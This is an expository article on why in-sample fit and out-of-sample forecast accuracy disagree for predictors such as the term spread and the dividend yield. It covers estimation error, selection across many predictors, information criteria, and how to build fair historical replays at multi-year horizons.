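# In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Evaluation of Predictors at Multi-Year Horizons

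## Two ways to score a predictor

Much forecasting research tests whether a variable observable today helps predict a later outcome. Economists have tested the term spread (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates) as a predictor of economic growth, and the ratio of dividends to share prices as a predictor of stock returns. A researcher can score such a variable by fitting a model to all the data and measuring how closely it matches them, or by holding back some of the data, forecasting them from the rest, and measuring the errors. The two scores often disagree. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, surveyed 93 articles and working papers on asset prices as predictors and ran their own tests on seven countries. They concluded that a statistically significant fit is little or no evidence that a predictor has been reliable.

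### The predictive regression

Most of this work rests on one equation, the predictive regression:

y(t+h) = a + b·x(t) + e(t+h)

Here x(t) is the predictor, known at date t, and y(t+h) is the outcome h periods later. Date t is the forecast origin and h is the horizon. The term e(t+h) is the part of the outcome that the predictor does not account for. The coefficients a and b are unknown, so the forecaster estimates them from past data, usually by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared gaps between the outcomes and the line. The gap for a given outcome is called a residual if the forecaster used that outcome to fit the line, and a forecast error if not.

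For a two-year forecast of growth with quarterly data, Stock and Watson define the outcome as 50·ln(GDP(t+8)/GDP(t)), where the factor of 50 converts eight quarters of growth into percent per year. They also include past growth as a predictor, because it helps forecast future growth and they want to measure what the term spread adds. The discussion below needs only a single predictor.

If b is zero, x drops out and only a constant remains. The obvious estimate of that constant is the average of past outcomes, so the historical average is often the benchmark, the simple forecast that a predictor has to beat. Benchmarks differ by field, and the usual one for exchange rates is "no change".

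### R² and out-of-sample R²

In-sample fit usually comes as R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared deviations of the outcomes from their own mean)

An R² of 0.3 means the regression line leaves 70 percent of the outcome's variation unexplained. Least squares with a constant can never produce a negative R² on the data used to fit it, because a flat line at the mean is always a possible fit and has an R² of zero. For the same reason, adding a predictor cannot lower R² on that data.

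For forecasts the basic quantity is the mean squared forecast error, or MSFE, the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, turned it into a counterpart of R²:

out-of-sample R² = 1 − (MSFE of the model) / (MSFE of the benchmark)

Their benchmark is the average return up to the period before the one being forecast. A positive value means the model had smaller squared errors than this average. The score can also be negative, with no lower limit. Stock and Watson report the ratio itself, the relative MSFE, so a relative MSFE of 0.9 corresponds to an out-of-sample R² of 0.1.

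### Ten invented years

Suppose the outcome is an asset's yearly return, in percent, and the predictor is a measure of how cheap the asset was at the end of the previous year, on a scale from one to six. The horizon is one year to keep the arithmetic short.

| Year of outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictor, end of previous year | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
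| Outcome (%) | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Least squares on all ten pairs gives a line with an intercept of 0.82 and a slope of 1.32. The squared residuals add up to 16.2 and the squared deviations from the mean outcome of 5.3 add up to 62.1, so R² is 1 − 16.2/62.1 = 0.74. The slope is nearly five times its standard error, so the predictor works by the usual standards.

A pseudo-out-of-sample test replays the last four years as a forecaster would have experienced them. At the end of year 6, the forecaster fits a line to the six completed pairs and uses the predictor's current value to forecast year 7. A year later, the forecaster refits the line to seven pairs. The rules about what the forecaster may know at each forecast origin matter a good deal in real applications, but here it is enough that every forecast uses only earlier data.

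| Year forecast | Estimated slope | Forecast from the line | Historical average | Outcome | Squared error, line | Squared error, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 2.10 | 11.30 | 5.00 | 8 | 10.89 | 9.00 |
| 8 | 1.62 | 7.98 | 5.43 | 5 | 8.86 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 1.42 | 1.66 | 5.38 | 3 | 1.79 | 5.64 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 5.97 | 5.11 | 7 | 1.05 | 3.57 |

The line's squared errors add up to 22.59, an MSFE of 5.65. The historical average's add up to 18.39, an MSFE of 4.60. Out-of-sample R² is therefore 1 − 5.65/4.60 = −0.23, so the historical average, which ignores the predictor, forecast these four years more accurately than the line.

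Some loss of accuracy on new data is normal. Duke University's teaching page *Simple forecasting models* gives an example with a mean squared error of 0.89 in the estimation period and 1.02 in the period held back, and treats the difference as unremarkable. The loss is worse in the invented data, and the column of slopes shows why. The first six years happened to give a slope of 2.10, well above the 1.32 estimated from all ten. In year 7 the predictor was higher than in any earlier year, so the forecaster multiplied an exaggerated slope by an unusually large value. With the full-sample line, which nobody could have had at the time, the squared errors over the same four years would have totalled 7.9, for a score of +0.57 against the same benchmark. The entire gap between +0.57 and −0.23 comes from having to estimate the line on six to nine observations.

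Four forecasts are also a very small sample. The line beat the average in years 9 and 10, lost narrowly in year 7 and badly in year 8. Without year 8, out-of-sample R² would be +0.25.

### The benchmark is part of the score

The same four forecasts score quite differently against other benchmarks. The line scores +0.85 against a constant forecast of zero, which does badly because returns in this example are mostly well above zero. It scores −0.53 against the mean of the four test years, 5.75, which no forecaster could have known beforehand.

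Published work uses all of these versions. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) uses the zero benchmark for its main results, on the grounds that the historical mean is a noisy estimate. Its appendix uses the historical mean instead, and the scores are generally lower, but the models rank in roughly the same order. *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (2026), a study of company investment, divides by the variation around the test-period mean. Its preferred model's advantage in R² is 0.047 under that convention and 0.067 with the training-period mean in the denominator.

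The historical average can be computed over different periods. Campbell and Thompson average returns back to 1871, although many of their predictors start decades later. They accept that this favors the average but argue that a real investor would have had the same advantage. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) uses a rolling window of recent returns. An out-of-sample R² is hard to interpret without its benchmark, and values with different benchmarks are not comparable.

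### Whether a relationship exists, and whether using it helps

People use both scores to answer two questions that sound alike. The first is whether the relationship exists in the population, meaning that the true b in the process that generates the data is not zero. The second is whether a forecaster who must estimate b from the available data would forecast better with the predictor than without it. In the invented data, the answer to the first question appears to be yes, and the answer to the second appears to be no for those four years.

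Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, call the two properties population-level and finite-sample predictive ability. Population-level ability is the accuracy a model would have if its coefficients were estimated on unlimited data, and finite-sample ability is its accuracy when they are estimated on a sample of the available size. The difference is sharpest for nested models, where the smaller model is the larger one with some coefficients set to zero. For example, the historical average is the predictive regression with b = 0. For these two models, a test of equal population-level accuracy amounts to a test of whether b is zero, and it can reject equal accuracy in favor of the regression even when the historical average had the lower MSFE in the sample.

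Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, warn in a footnote that a predictor can forecast worse than the historical average and still earn a statistically significant out-of-sample result, because the test is ultimately about whether b equals zero. It is therefore a mistake to read the asterisk as evidence that the predictor would have improved forecasts.

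Clark and McCracken (2009), in *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability*, developed a way to test, without held-out data, whether using a predictor improves forecasts. In the simplest case, with one extra predictor and a one-step forecast, using the predictor neither improves nor worsens accuracy on average when the true coefficient is as large as its standard error. Below that, the noise from estimating the coefficient adds more forecast error than the predictor removes. The usual test statistic must exceed 5.217 to show an improvement at the 10 percent level, compared with 2.706 for the ordinary test of b = 0. At that level, a statistic of 4 is enough evidence that the predictor is related to the outcome, but not that using it improves forecasts.

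In *Designing for Prediction*, Tipton (2026) expresses the same hurdle in terms of R², with a formula for the smallest population R² (the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors account for in the population) at which a regression can be expected to beat the sample mean. With one predictor, and with every observation having equal influence on the fit, the threshold is 0.28 for ten observations, about 0.10 for thirty and 0.03 for a hundred. The formula applies to independent units, each forecast from all the others, so it is only a rough guide to time series, where early forecasts use less data than late ones. But it shows that a predictor with a real relationship to the outcome can still forecast worse than the sample mean when the sample is short.

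Tipton also reanalyzed a study that predicted people's sociability from 1,821 measures of smartphone use in 624 participants. Those measures explain an estimated 22 percent of the variance in the population. Ridge regression, which shrinks its coefficients toward zero to limit noise, explained 8.8 percent out of sample. The figures differ because the 22 percent describes the link between phone use and sociability, while the 8.8 percent also depends on the number of participants and would rise with more of them.

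By the same reasoning, a bad replay does not prove that a predictor is worthless. A replay averages over origins at which the forecaster had less data than exists now. Campbell and Thompson (2005), in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, the working-paper version of their 2008 article, show that a variable that truly predicts returns, with a constant coefficient, is still quite likely to do badly out of sample for an extended period. A good replay may also be luck, because sampling variation alone can produce a relative MSFE below one. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, distinguish the two aims and add that the better forecasting model may even be misspecified, meaning its form differs from the process behind the data. They also argue that in-sample tests are usually more credible evidence on whether a relationship exists, which Welch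 and Goyal dispute.

### Why several years ahead is the hard case

All of this gets harder as the horizon grows, first because there are fewer separate outcomes. Fifty years of data contain fifty one-year returns but only five non-overlapping ten-year returns. Researchers usually start a new ten-year return every year, which yields 41 of them, but consecutive returns share nine of their ten years, so together they contain far less information than 41 independent returns would.

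Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, asked how many held-out observations are needed for a given reduction in MSFE to be significant. Under the simplest assumptions (normal errors, independent over time and between the two models), the ratio of MSFEs follows an F distribution, and a 20 percent reduction needs roughly 220 forecasts to pass a one-sided 5 percent test. Two models of the same outcome usually err in the same direction, so fewer forecasts are needed. Even so, no modern economy has close to 220 separate ten-year outcomes.

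Each outcome is also known only at the end of its horizon, so the most recent pair a forecaster can use at origin t has a predictor from t − h. In the invented example, the forecaster had six pairs at the end of year 6. With a three-year horizon there would have been four, and at most two of them would have had outcomes that didn't overlap.

The delay also gives the relationship more time to change. For a ten-year forecast made at the end of 2016, the newest pair used to estimate the coefficients matches a predictor value from the end of 2006 with the return over the following decade. Nobody can check the forecast until the end of 2026, and it will work only if the estimated relationship holds until then, despite any changes in interest rates, regulation or the composition of the market.

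## How estimation error and selection separate the best fit from the best forecast

In the invented data, the forecaster lost to the historical average because six to nine observations gave a poor estimate of the line. The average size of such losses is predictable and depends on the number of coefficients estimated and the number of observations.

### What an extra coefficient does to the fit and to the forecast

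Adding a predictor cannot raise the sum of squared residuals, since least squares can always set the new variable's coefficient to zero and keep the old fit. The sum almost always falls, because even a useless variable has some chance correlation with the noise.

Geometry gives the size of the fall. Treat the n outcomes as one point in a space with n dimensions, one per observation. Suppose the model has the right form and k coefficients, and that each outcome equals a true value plus independent noise of variance σ². The noise then contributes σ² in expected squared length along each of the n dimensions. The fits that k coefficients can produce fill a flat region with k dimensions, and least squares picks the point in that region closest to the data. In doing so it absorbs the noise that lies along those k dimensions and leaves the rest as residuals. The expected sum of squared residuals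 is (n − k)σ², so on average per observation:

expected in-sample error = σ²(1 − k/n)

Now take new outcomes at the same predictor values. Their own noise contributes σ² each. The noise absorbed from the old data is still in the fitted values, where it adds kσ² in total:

expected error on new outcomes = σ²(1 + k/n)

Each coefficient lowers the in-sample error by σ²/n and raises the error on new outcomes by the same amount. With k coefficients, the gap between the two errors is 2σ²k/n, which statisticians call "optimism".

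A forecaster usually faces new predictor values as well as new outcomes. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) proved in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* that the expected error of least squares is at least as large at new predictor values as at the old ones, whatever the true relationship. For normally distributed predictors and a correct linear model without a constant, their formula implies an error of σ²(1 + k/(n − k − 1)). With 50 observations, the three errors are as follows, in multiples of σ².

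| Coefficients | In-sample | New outcomes, old predictor values | New outcomes, new predictor values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 1.69 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 5.44 |

With 40 coefficients, the model appears to have removed four fifths of the noise, but its forecasts have more than five times the error of forecasts made with the true coefficients. The stock-return regression that uses every predictor at once, discussed later, is a real case. At k = n the fit is perfect. *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (2025) notes that the error on new data can then be high unless something restrains the coefficients.

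These are averages, and forecasts at extreme predictor values are much worse. In Rosset and Tibshirani's simulations with 100 observations and 50 predictors, the formula was very accurate for normally distributed predictors but too low for predictors with occasional extreme values. In the invented data, the year 7 predictor value is extreme, at 6 after six values that averaged 3. By the standard formula for a fitted line, estimation error adds 1.07σ² to the expected squared error in year 7, compared with an average of 2σ²/6, or 0.33σ², over the six values used in the fit.

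### When a real predictor is worth using

So far the extra coefficients have brought no benefit. A real predictor brings some, which the forecaster has to weigh against the error from estimating its coefficient.

Take the predictive regression with true slope b, and let σx² be the variance of the predictor. A forecaster who leaves the predictor out misses the part of the outcome that it accounts for, which raises the expected squared error by b²σx². A forecaster who includes it has one more coefficient to estimate, at a cost of about σ²/n. Both estimate a constant, so that cost roughly cancels. Including the predictor helps on average only if

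n·b²σx²/σ² > 1

Suppose the true R² is 1 percent, a plausible order of magnitude for a monthly stock return. Then b²σx²/σ² is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, and multiplying it by the number of observations n gives a ratio of about 0.5 for 50 observations and 2 for 200. With 50 observations, leaving the predictor out adds about 1 percent of σ² to the expected squared forecast error, while estimating its slope adds 2 percent, so including the predictor makes forecasts worse even though its effect is real. With 200 observations, including it improves forecasts. The break-even point is 99 observations. The expected out-of-sample R² is roughly the true R² minus 1/n, which gives −1 percent for 50 observations and +0.5 percent for 200, so estimation error removes about half of the predictor's potential gain even in the larger sample.

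The thresholds from Tipton given earlier, such as 0.28 for ten observations, are about three times as high as this rule implies. The arithmetic gives Tipton's numbers if the benchmark is the mean of the whole sample, which has the advantage over a historical average of including the outcome being forecast.

Significance tests are a poor guide to whether a predictor is above the threshold. The ratio is the square of the number of standard errors between the true slope and zero. At 50 observations the true slope is therefore 0.71 standard errors from zero, and a two-sided 5 percent test finds it significant in about 11 percent of samples. An estimate with the right sign must be at least 2.8 times the true slope to be significant, so the samples that look most convincing also give the most exaggerated forecasts. At 200 observations, where the predictor improves the forecast, the same test fails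 to detect it in about 70 percent of samples.

The n in these formulas counts independent outcomes. With five non-overlapping ten-year returns, the true R² must exceed 1/6, or about 17 percent, for the gain from using the predictor to outweigh the error from estimating its coefficient. Overlapping returns lower that threshold somewhat because they add some information.

### A test for whether the estimate is precise enough

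Clark and McCracken built this break-even point into their in-sample test. In large samples, a t-statistic (the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error) varies around the true coefficient divided by the same standard error, with a variance of one. The ordinary test measures how far the t-statistic lies from zero, whereas Clark and McCracken measure its distance from one, the break-even value. For a one-sided test at the 10 percent level, this raises the critical value from 1.28 to 2.28.

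Trenkler and Toutenburg had found the same break-even condition in 1992, under assumptions that rule out most economic data, such as normal errors and predictors unaffected by past outcomes. Clark and McCracken derive an approximation for more realistic data by assuming a coefficient so small that, at the given sample size, including the predictor reduces forecast error about as much as estimating the coefficient increases it. For horizons beyond one period, their theory covers only a single added predictor. They also recommend a bootstrap, which simulates the data many times using the historical predictor values, a coefficient of break-even size and errors with the correlation that multi-period outcomes have. The simulations show how large the test statistic gets when the predictor brings no net gain.

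The method was checked on simulated data resembling US stock returns, with companies' net share issuance as the predictor. Each simulated sample has 30 years of monthly data. The table shows the share of samples that pass each test at the 10 percent level, using bootstrap critical values.

| True coefficient | Ordinary test, 1 month | New test, 1 month | Ordinary test, 12 months | New test, 12 months |
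| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 8.9% | 0.8% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| Break-even | 34.3% | 8.4% | 35.0% | 13.3% |
| Large enough to help | 55.8% | 20.8% | 53.5% | 25.3% |

A predictor at break-even passes the ordinary test in a third of samples, even though the researcher should not expect it to improve forecasts in any of them. The new test holds that rate near 10 percent at one month and a little above it at twelve. But at the one-month horizon it misses a useful predictor about four times in five, and even with fifty years of data it detects one only 37 percent of the time. Passing the new test is therefore fairly strong evidence that a predictor will help, while failing it is weak evidence that it won't.

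Clark and McCracken then tested 16 predictors of US stock returns on data from 1956 to 2002. At the one-month horizon, seven predictors pass the ordinary test at the 10 percent level and none pass the new one. The highest t-statistic is 2.14. At twelve months, seven pass the ordinary test with textbook critical values and three pass it with bootstrap values. Only the return on long-term bonds passes the new test, with a t-statistic of 4.02. One pass among 16 predictors at the 10 percent level is unremarkable, but the bond return's p-value of 0.002 stays below 5 percent even when multiplied by 16.

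The test concerns a forecast made at the end of the sample using all the data, so a predictor that barely passes can still forecast worse than the benchmark in an out-of-sample evaluation, where earlier forecasts use less data.

### The same error in a trading record

Many investors judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average profit divided by its standard deviation. Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan (2025), in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models*, derived approximate formulas for the fraction of an in-sample Sharpe ratio that remains on new data, which they call the replication ratio. The formulas apply to a trader who forecasts returns by least squares and takes positions in proportion to the forecasts, adjusted for risk.

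With p predictive signals for each of m assets and n periods of data, the in-sample average profit is too high by pm/n, in units that depend on how the trader scales positions. This is the k/n term again, with k = pm coefficients. Out of sample, the expected profit equals that of a trader who knows the true coefficients, but profits vary more, so the Sharpe ratio is lower.

Estimation error affects profits differently from squared forecast errors. Profit is proportional to the position, so over many samples the positions that are too large offset those that are too small, whereas squared errors add up whether the estimate is too high or too low. For the predictor with a true R² of 1 percent and 50 observations, in the simplest case of one asset with an average return of zero, the formulas give a Sharpe ratio per period of about 0.16 in-sample and 0.06 out of sample, compared with a true value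 of 0.10. The replication ratio is about 35 percent, and it rises to about 68 percent with 200 observations. With 50 observations, the estimated slope therefore worsens the MSFE but still earns money on average, so whether it is useful depends on what the forecast is for.

Jacquier and colleagues also built strategies for 12 commodity futures from signals based on past returns. One model lets every future respond to every signal and needs 444 coefficients. The other uses three coefficients that all the futures share.

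| Data | Model | In-sample Sharpe ratio | Out-of-sample Sharpe ratio | Replication ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Historical | 444 coefficients | 3.6 | 0.3 | 9% |
| Historical | 3 coefficients | 0.7 | 0.5 | 68% |
| Simulated | 444 coefficients | 8.2 | 3.1 | 38% |
| Simulated | 3 coefficients | 0.9 | 0.6 | 70% |

On the historical data, the model that looked five times better in-sample did worse out of sample. In the simulation, the large model generated the returns, so its extra coefficients were real. It remained far ahead out of sample, although it kept a smaller fraction of its in-sample score than the small model did. A low replication ratio means that the backtest overstates a strategy's performance, but the strategy may still be the better one.

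They also tested 39 monthly predictors of the US stock market since 1926, drawing five million random combinations of predictors and periods. The replication ratio fell as the number of predictors grew and rose with the length of the estimation sample, much as the formulas imply. This agreement is partly by construction, because they chose the strength of the signals in the formulas to match the out-of-sample Sharpe ratios. Their analysis also assumes that the researcher tried only one model. Someone who tried many and kept the best should expect a lower replication ratio.

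### Searching among many predictors

Suppose a researcher tests 20 independent predictors, all of them useless, at the 5 percent level. Each has a 95 percent chance of failing the test. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or 36 percent, so the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. If the researcher then reports only the strongest result, readers see a "significant" predictor in a regression with one slope and no sign of the other 19 tests.

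The winner's forecasts are also worse than those of a useless predictor picked at random. The geometry above explains why. If least squares absorbs noise with a squared length of 5, the in-sample sum of squared errors falls by 5 compared with the true coefficients. The same noise affects every later forecast, and over a test period of equal length it raises the sum by 5 on average. Hansen (2010) proved in *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models* that the in-sample gain equals the average out-of-sample loss in large samples for a wide class of models, provided that the forecaster scores the model by the same criterion used to estimate it. The k/n formulas give this relationship as an average over all possible samples. Hansen's result is stronger because it applies to the sample at hand, so the more a particular fit owes to absorbed noise, the worse its forecasts should be.

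Hansen's calculations for useless predictors show the effect of a wider search. They use 100 observations for estimation, 100 for testing, and noise with a variance of one.

| Predictors tried | In-sample gain of the best-fitting one | Its expected loss out of sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 2.76 | 2.81 |
| 10 | 3.76 | 3.84 |
| 20 | 4.85 | 4.94 |

Both columns are changes in the sum of squared errors, which would be about 100 without any predictor. With 20 candidates, the researcher would forecast better by picking the one with the worst fit, because its estimated coefficient is close to zero and so adds almost no forecast error.

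Hansen separates a model's in-sample fit into its genuine quality, "ordinary" noise that doesn't depend on the estimated coefficients, and "deceptive" noise that estimation adds. Ordinary noise makes it harder to tell good models from bad ones. Deceptive noise is worse because it raises the in-sample score while lowering the expected out-of-sample score. The model with the best fit may still forecast best when the candidates differ a lot in genuine quality, but when they are about equally good, a search for the best fit picks the model with the most deceptive noise.

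Hansen forecast 131 US macroeconomic series one year ahead. The benchmark predicted each series from its current value and an index of the common movement of all the series. He then added whichever of 260 other variables most improved the fit over 1960–1994. For the unemployment rate, the addition cut the in-sample mean squared error from 1.02 to 0.55 but raised the out-of-sample error from 0.26 to 0.56. For employment, it cut the in-sample error from 46.7 to 36.1 but raised the out-of-sample error from 25.1 to 34.4. The extra variable improved the in-sample fit for all nine main series but worsened the out-of-sample forecasts for seven. The exceptions were the Treasury bond yield, where the out-of-sample error fell from 0.62 to 0.44, and consumer prices, where it barely changed.

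Selection probably can't account for all of this. In 420 independent months, the best of 260 useless variables would cut the in-sample error by only about 2 percent. Year-ahead outcomes overlap, so the effective number of observations is closer to 35, and the cut could reach about a quarter. That is still well below the 46 percent fall in the error for unemployment. A relationship that held before 1995 and then changed would produce the same pattern, and it can't be distinguished from selection in this experiment.

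In another experiment, Hansen modeled five US interest rates, each from the recent values of all five, using one to twelve monthly lags. Each added lag brings 25 more coefficients. He estimated the models on odd-numbered months and scored them on even-numbered months, then did the reverse. Both halves cover the same years, so here a change in the relationship over time cannot explain a difference in fit between them. The in-sample fit improved with every added lag, up to twelve, but two lags gave the best fit to the other half in both cases.

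### What adjusted R², AIC and BIC correct

Several standard measures try to remove the advantage that extra coefficients give to in-sample fit. Wickham (2019), in *Model Selection*, lists the usual formulas, with RSS for the sum of squared residuals:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)·(n − 1)/(n − k)

AIC = n·log(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n·log(RSS/n) + k·log(n)

Higher is better for adjusted R², and lower is better for AIC (the Akaike information criterion) and BIC (the Bayesian information criterion).

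Adjusted R² in effect divides the sum of squared residuals by n − k instead of n. The expected sum is (n − k)σ², so the result equals the noise variance σ² on average. This removes the factor 1 − k/n that makes the in-sample fit look too good, but it leaves out the factor 1 + k/n that applies to forecasts.

AIC corrects for both the reduction in in-sample error from fitting the coefficients and the increase in forecast error from estimating them. The ratio of the expected forecast error to the expected in-sample error is (1 + k/n)/(1 − k/n), whose logarithm is about 2k/n, and multiplying by n gives AIC's penalty of 2k. Mallows' Cp makes the same correction without the logarithm, by adding an estimate of 2σ²k/n to the in-sample error. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University (2015) present AIC and Cp as approximations to leave-one-out cross-validation, which forecasts each observation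 from a model fitted to all the others.

BIC's penalty is heavier and grows with the sample, so it requires stronger evidence for each extra predictor. The k/n formulas do not imply this penalty. Each of the three rules amounts to a threshold for the squared t-statistic of an added predictor. The next table gives large-sample approximations of these thresholds, with the ordinary 5 percent test and Clark and McCracken's 10 percent test for comparison.

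| Rule | Squared t-statistic must exceed | Chance that a useless predictor passes | Chance that at least one of 20 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusted R² | 1.00 | 32% | over 99% |
| AIC | 2.00 | 16% | 97% |
| Ordinary 5 percent test | 3.84 | 5% | 64% |
| Clark and McCracken, 10 percent | 5.22 | 2% | 36% |
| BIC, 200 observations | 5.30 | 2% | 35% |

The stricter rules also discard more predictors that would help. The predictor with a true R² of 1 percent improves forecasts at 200 observations, but AIC keeps it in about half of samples and BIC in about 19 percent.

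These penalties depend on the number of coefficients in the final model, not on how many candidates the researcher tried, so a regression with one predictor chosen from 260 carries the same penalty as a regression with one predictor chosen in advance. Adjusted R², AIC and BIC therefore rank models of equal size exactly as plain R² would. In Hansen's calculation with useless predictors, AIC estimates the out-of-sample score almost exactly when there is one candidate, but for the best of 20 it is too favorable by 7.79, nearly four times the penalty of 2 that it applied. In the interest-rate experiment, where the models differed in size, two lags forecast best, but AIC selected ten in both halves of the data, and BIC selected two in one half and one in the other.

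Hansen suggests combining many models instead of choosing one, since averaging similar models dilutes the misleading noise that a search would select. A researcher who wants a single predictor can use a stricter test, such as the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, the t-statistic must then exceed 3.02. The predictor with a true R² of 1 percent would pass that test in only about 5 percent of samples of 200 observations. It would need nearly 1,500 independent outcomes to pass 80 percent of the time.

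## How to replay history fairly

Penalties such as AIC estimate how much accuracy a model will lose on new data. A pseudo-out-of-sample test measures that loss, because each of its forecasts includes the estimation error a forecaster would have made at the time. The accuracy of the result depends on how well the test reconstructs what the forecaster knew, and mistakes are easy to make at a horizon of several years.

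### The procedure

Suppose the data cover periods 1 to T and the horizon is h.

1. Choose the first forecast origin, late enough to leave a usable estimation sample.
2. Estimate the predictive regression on the data available at that origin.
3. Put the current value of the predictor into the fitted equation and record the forecast for h periods later. Record the benchmark's forecast as well.
4. Move the origin forward one period and repeat steps 2 and 3. Stop at T − h, the last origin whose outcome has already happened.
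5. Compare both sets of forecasts with the outcomes and compute the out-of-sample R² or another score.

Step 2 needs special care at long horizons because the last usable predictor value at origin t comes from t − h. Newer values, up to and including x(t), cannot enter the regression yet.

Suppose a researcher forecasts ten-year returns using a predictor with yearly values from the end of 1925 to the end of 2025. To have twenty complete pairs of predictor values and returns before making the first forecast, the researcher has to wait until the end of 1954.

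| Origin (end of year) | Complete pairs | Predictor date in newest pair | Return in newest pair | Period forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1954 | 20 | 1944 | 1945–54 | 1955–64 |
| 1955 | 21 | 1945 | 1946–55 | 1956–65 |
| 1985 | 51 | 1975 | 1976–85 | 1986–95 |
| 2015 | 81 | 2005 | 2006–15 | 2016–25 |

The replay produces 62 forecasts, which overlap heavily. The ten pairs with predictor values from 2006 to 2015 never enter a regression and are used only for scoring. *Evaluating Direct Multi-Step Forecasts* (Clark and McCracken, 2005) shows that the largest estimation sample in such a replay has T − 2h observations, which here is 101 − 20 = 81.

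The usual mistake comes from the layout of the data. A researcher builds a table that pairs each predictor date with the following ten-year return, then trains on every row before 1954. Nine of those rows contain returns that end after 1954. The latest covers 1954–63 and shares nine of its ten years with the return the model will forecast.

The same rule applies to the benchmark, which can be computed in more than one way. At the end of 1954, the forecaster can average the 20 completed ten-year returns, or average the 29 yearly returns since 1926 and multiply by ten. The first method counts 1935 ten times and 1954 only once, so it gives little weight to the most recent years.

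### Expanding and rolling windows

In the table above, the estimation sample grows with every origin. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Inoue and Rossi, 2011) calls this expanding window "recursive" and distinguishes it from two alternatives. With a rolling window, the forecaster re-estimates the model at each origin on the most recent R observations. With a fixed window, the forecaster estimates the model only once, on the first R observations.

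The expanding window is best if the relationship is stable, because it uses all the data. If the relationship has changed, old data pull the estimate toward a value that no longer applies, and a rolling window may do better despite its larger estimation error.

Suppose the mean of a yearly return changed by δ thirty years ago, and the data go back ninety years. The historical average over all ninety years is off by two thirds of δ, which adds 0.44δ² to the expected squared error, and estimation error adds σ²/90. A thirty-year rolling average avoids this bias, but its estimation error is σ²/30. The rolling average has the smaller expected squared error if δ is larger than about 0.22σ. Welch and Goyal put the standard deviation of the yearly US equity premium, the stock return minus the short-term interest rate, at 17.79 percent since 1872. The mean would therefore have to shift by about 4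 percentage points, most of the average premium of 4.85 percent, for dropping the first sixty years of data to improve the forecast.

A long horizon also makes the rolling window less recent than it sounds. In the ten-year example, a window of thirty pairs at the end of 2015 uses predictor values from 1976 to 2005, which are more than 24 years old on average.

### The start date and the window length

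The evaluator has to choose the first forecast origin, and that choice can change whether a predictor appears to work. Welch and Goyal tried several starting rules, including one that begins forecasts twenty years after a variable's data start and another that begins them in 1965. For five-year stock returns, the out-of-sample R² of the term spread is −26.52 percent under the first rule and +10.46 percent under the second. For the default spread, the gap between the yields of riskier and safer corporate bonds, the R² rises from −59.33 to +4.97 percent. The first rule includes forecasts from around 1940, when a forecaster had seen only about fifteen overlapping five-year returns.

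A researcher who tries several start dates for the test period and reports the best one is searching over dates, much like the search over predictors in the previous section. Hansen and Timmermann (2011), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated how often this produces false positives in a 5 percent test of whether a larger model beats its benchmark. They used an expanding window and let the test period start anywhere between 10 and 90 percent of the way through the sample. With one useless extra predictor, at least one start date gave a "significant" result 14.8 percent of the time. With five useless predictors, the figure was nearly 22 percent. These false positives were most common when the test period began late in the sample and was therefore short.

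Their remedy is to compute the p-value for every start date in that range, take the smallest, and compare it with the distribution of the smallest p-value when the predictor is useless. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3 percent to be significant at the 5 percent level, and below 2.9 percent at the 10 percent level.

Hansen and Timmermann applied this to monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2008. With the default spread as predictor, replays that start between the early 1950s and the early 1970s consistently give p-values below 5 to 10 percent, while earlier and later starts give no evidence of predictability. The smallest p-value, 3 percent, is not significant even at the 10 percent level after the correction. The dividend yield passes the corrected test, with a smallest p-value below 0.1 percent, but the evidence comes almost entirely from test periods that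 begin in the late 1990s or later. They also forecast monthly inflation with four summary measures of 131 economic series. The p-value is close to one for the earliest start dates and falls below 10 percent for starts in the early 1980s. The smallest, 2.3 percent, also fails the corrected test.

A researcher who doesn't want to run every split can report the result for a halfway split next to the preferred one. A useless predictor passes a 5 percent test at the halfway point 5 percent of the time, so it can't pass both tests more often than that, however the researcher chose the preferred split. This only works if the halfway point is set by convention, and the researcher could still search over other settings.

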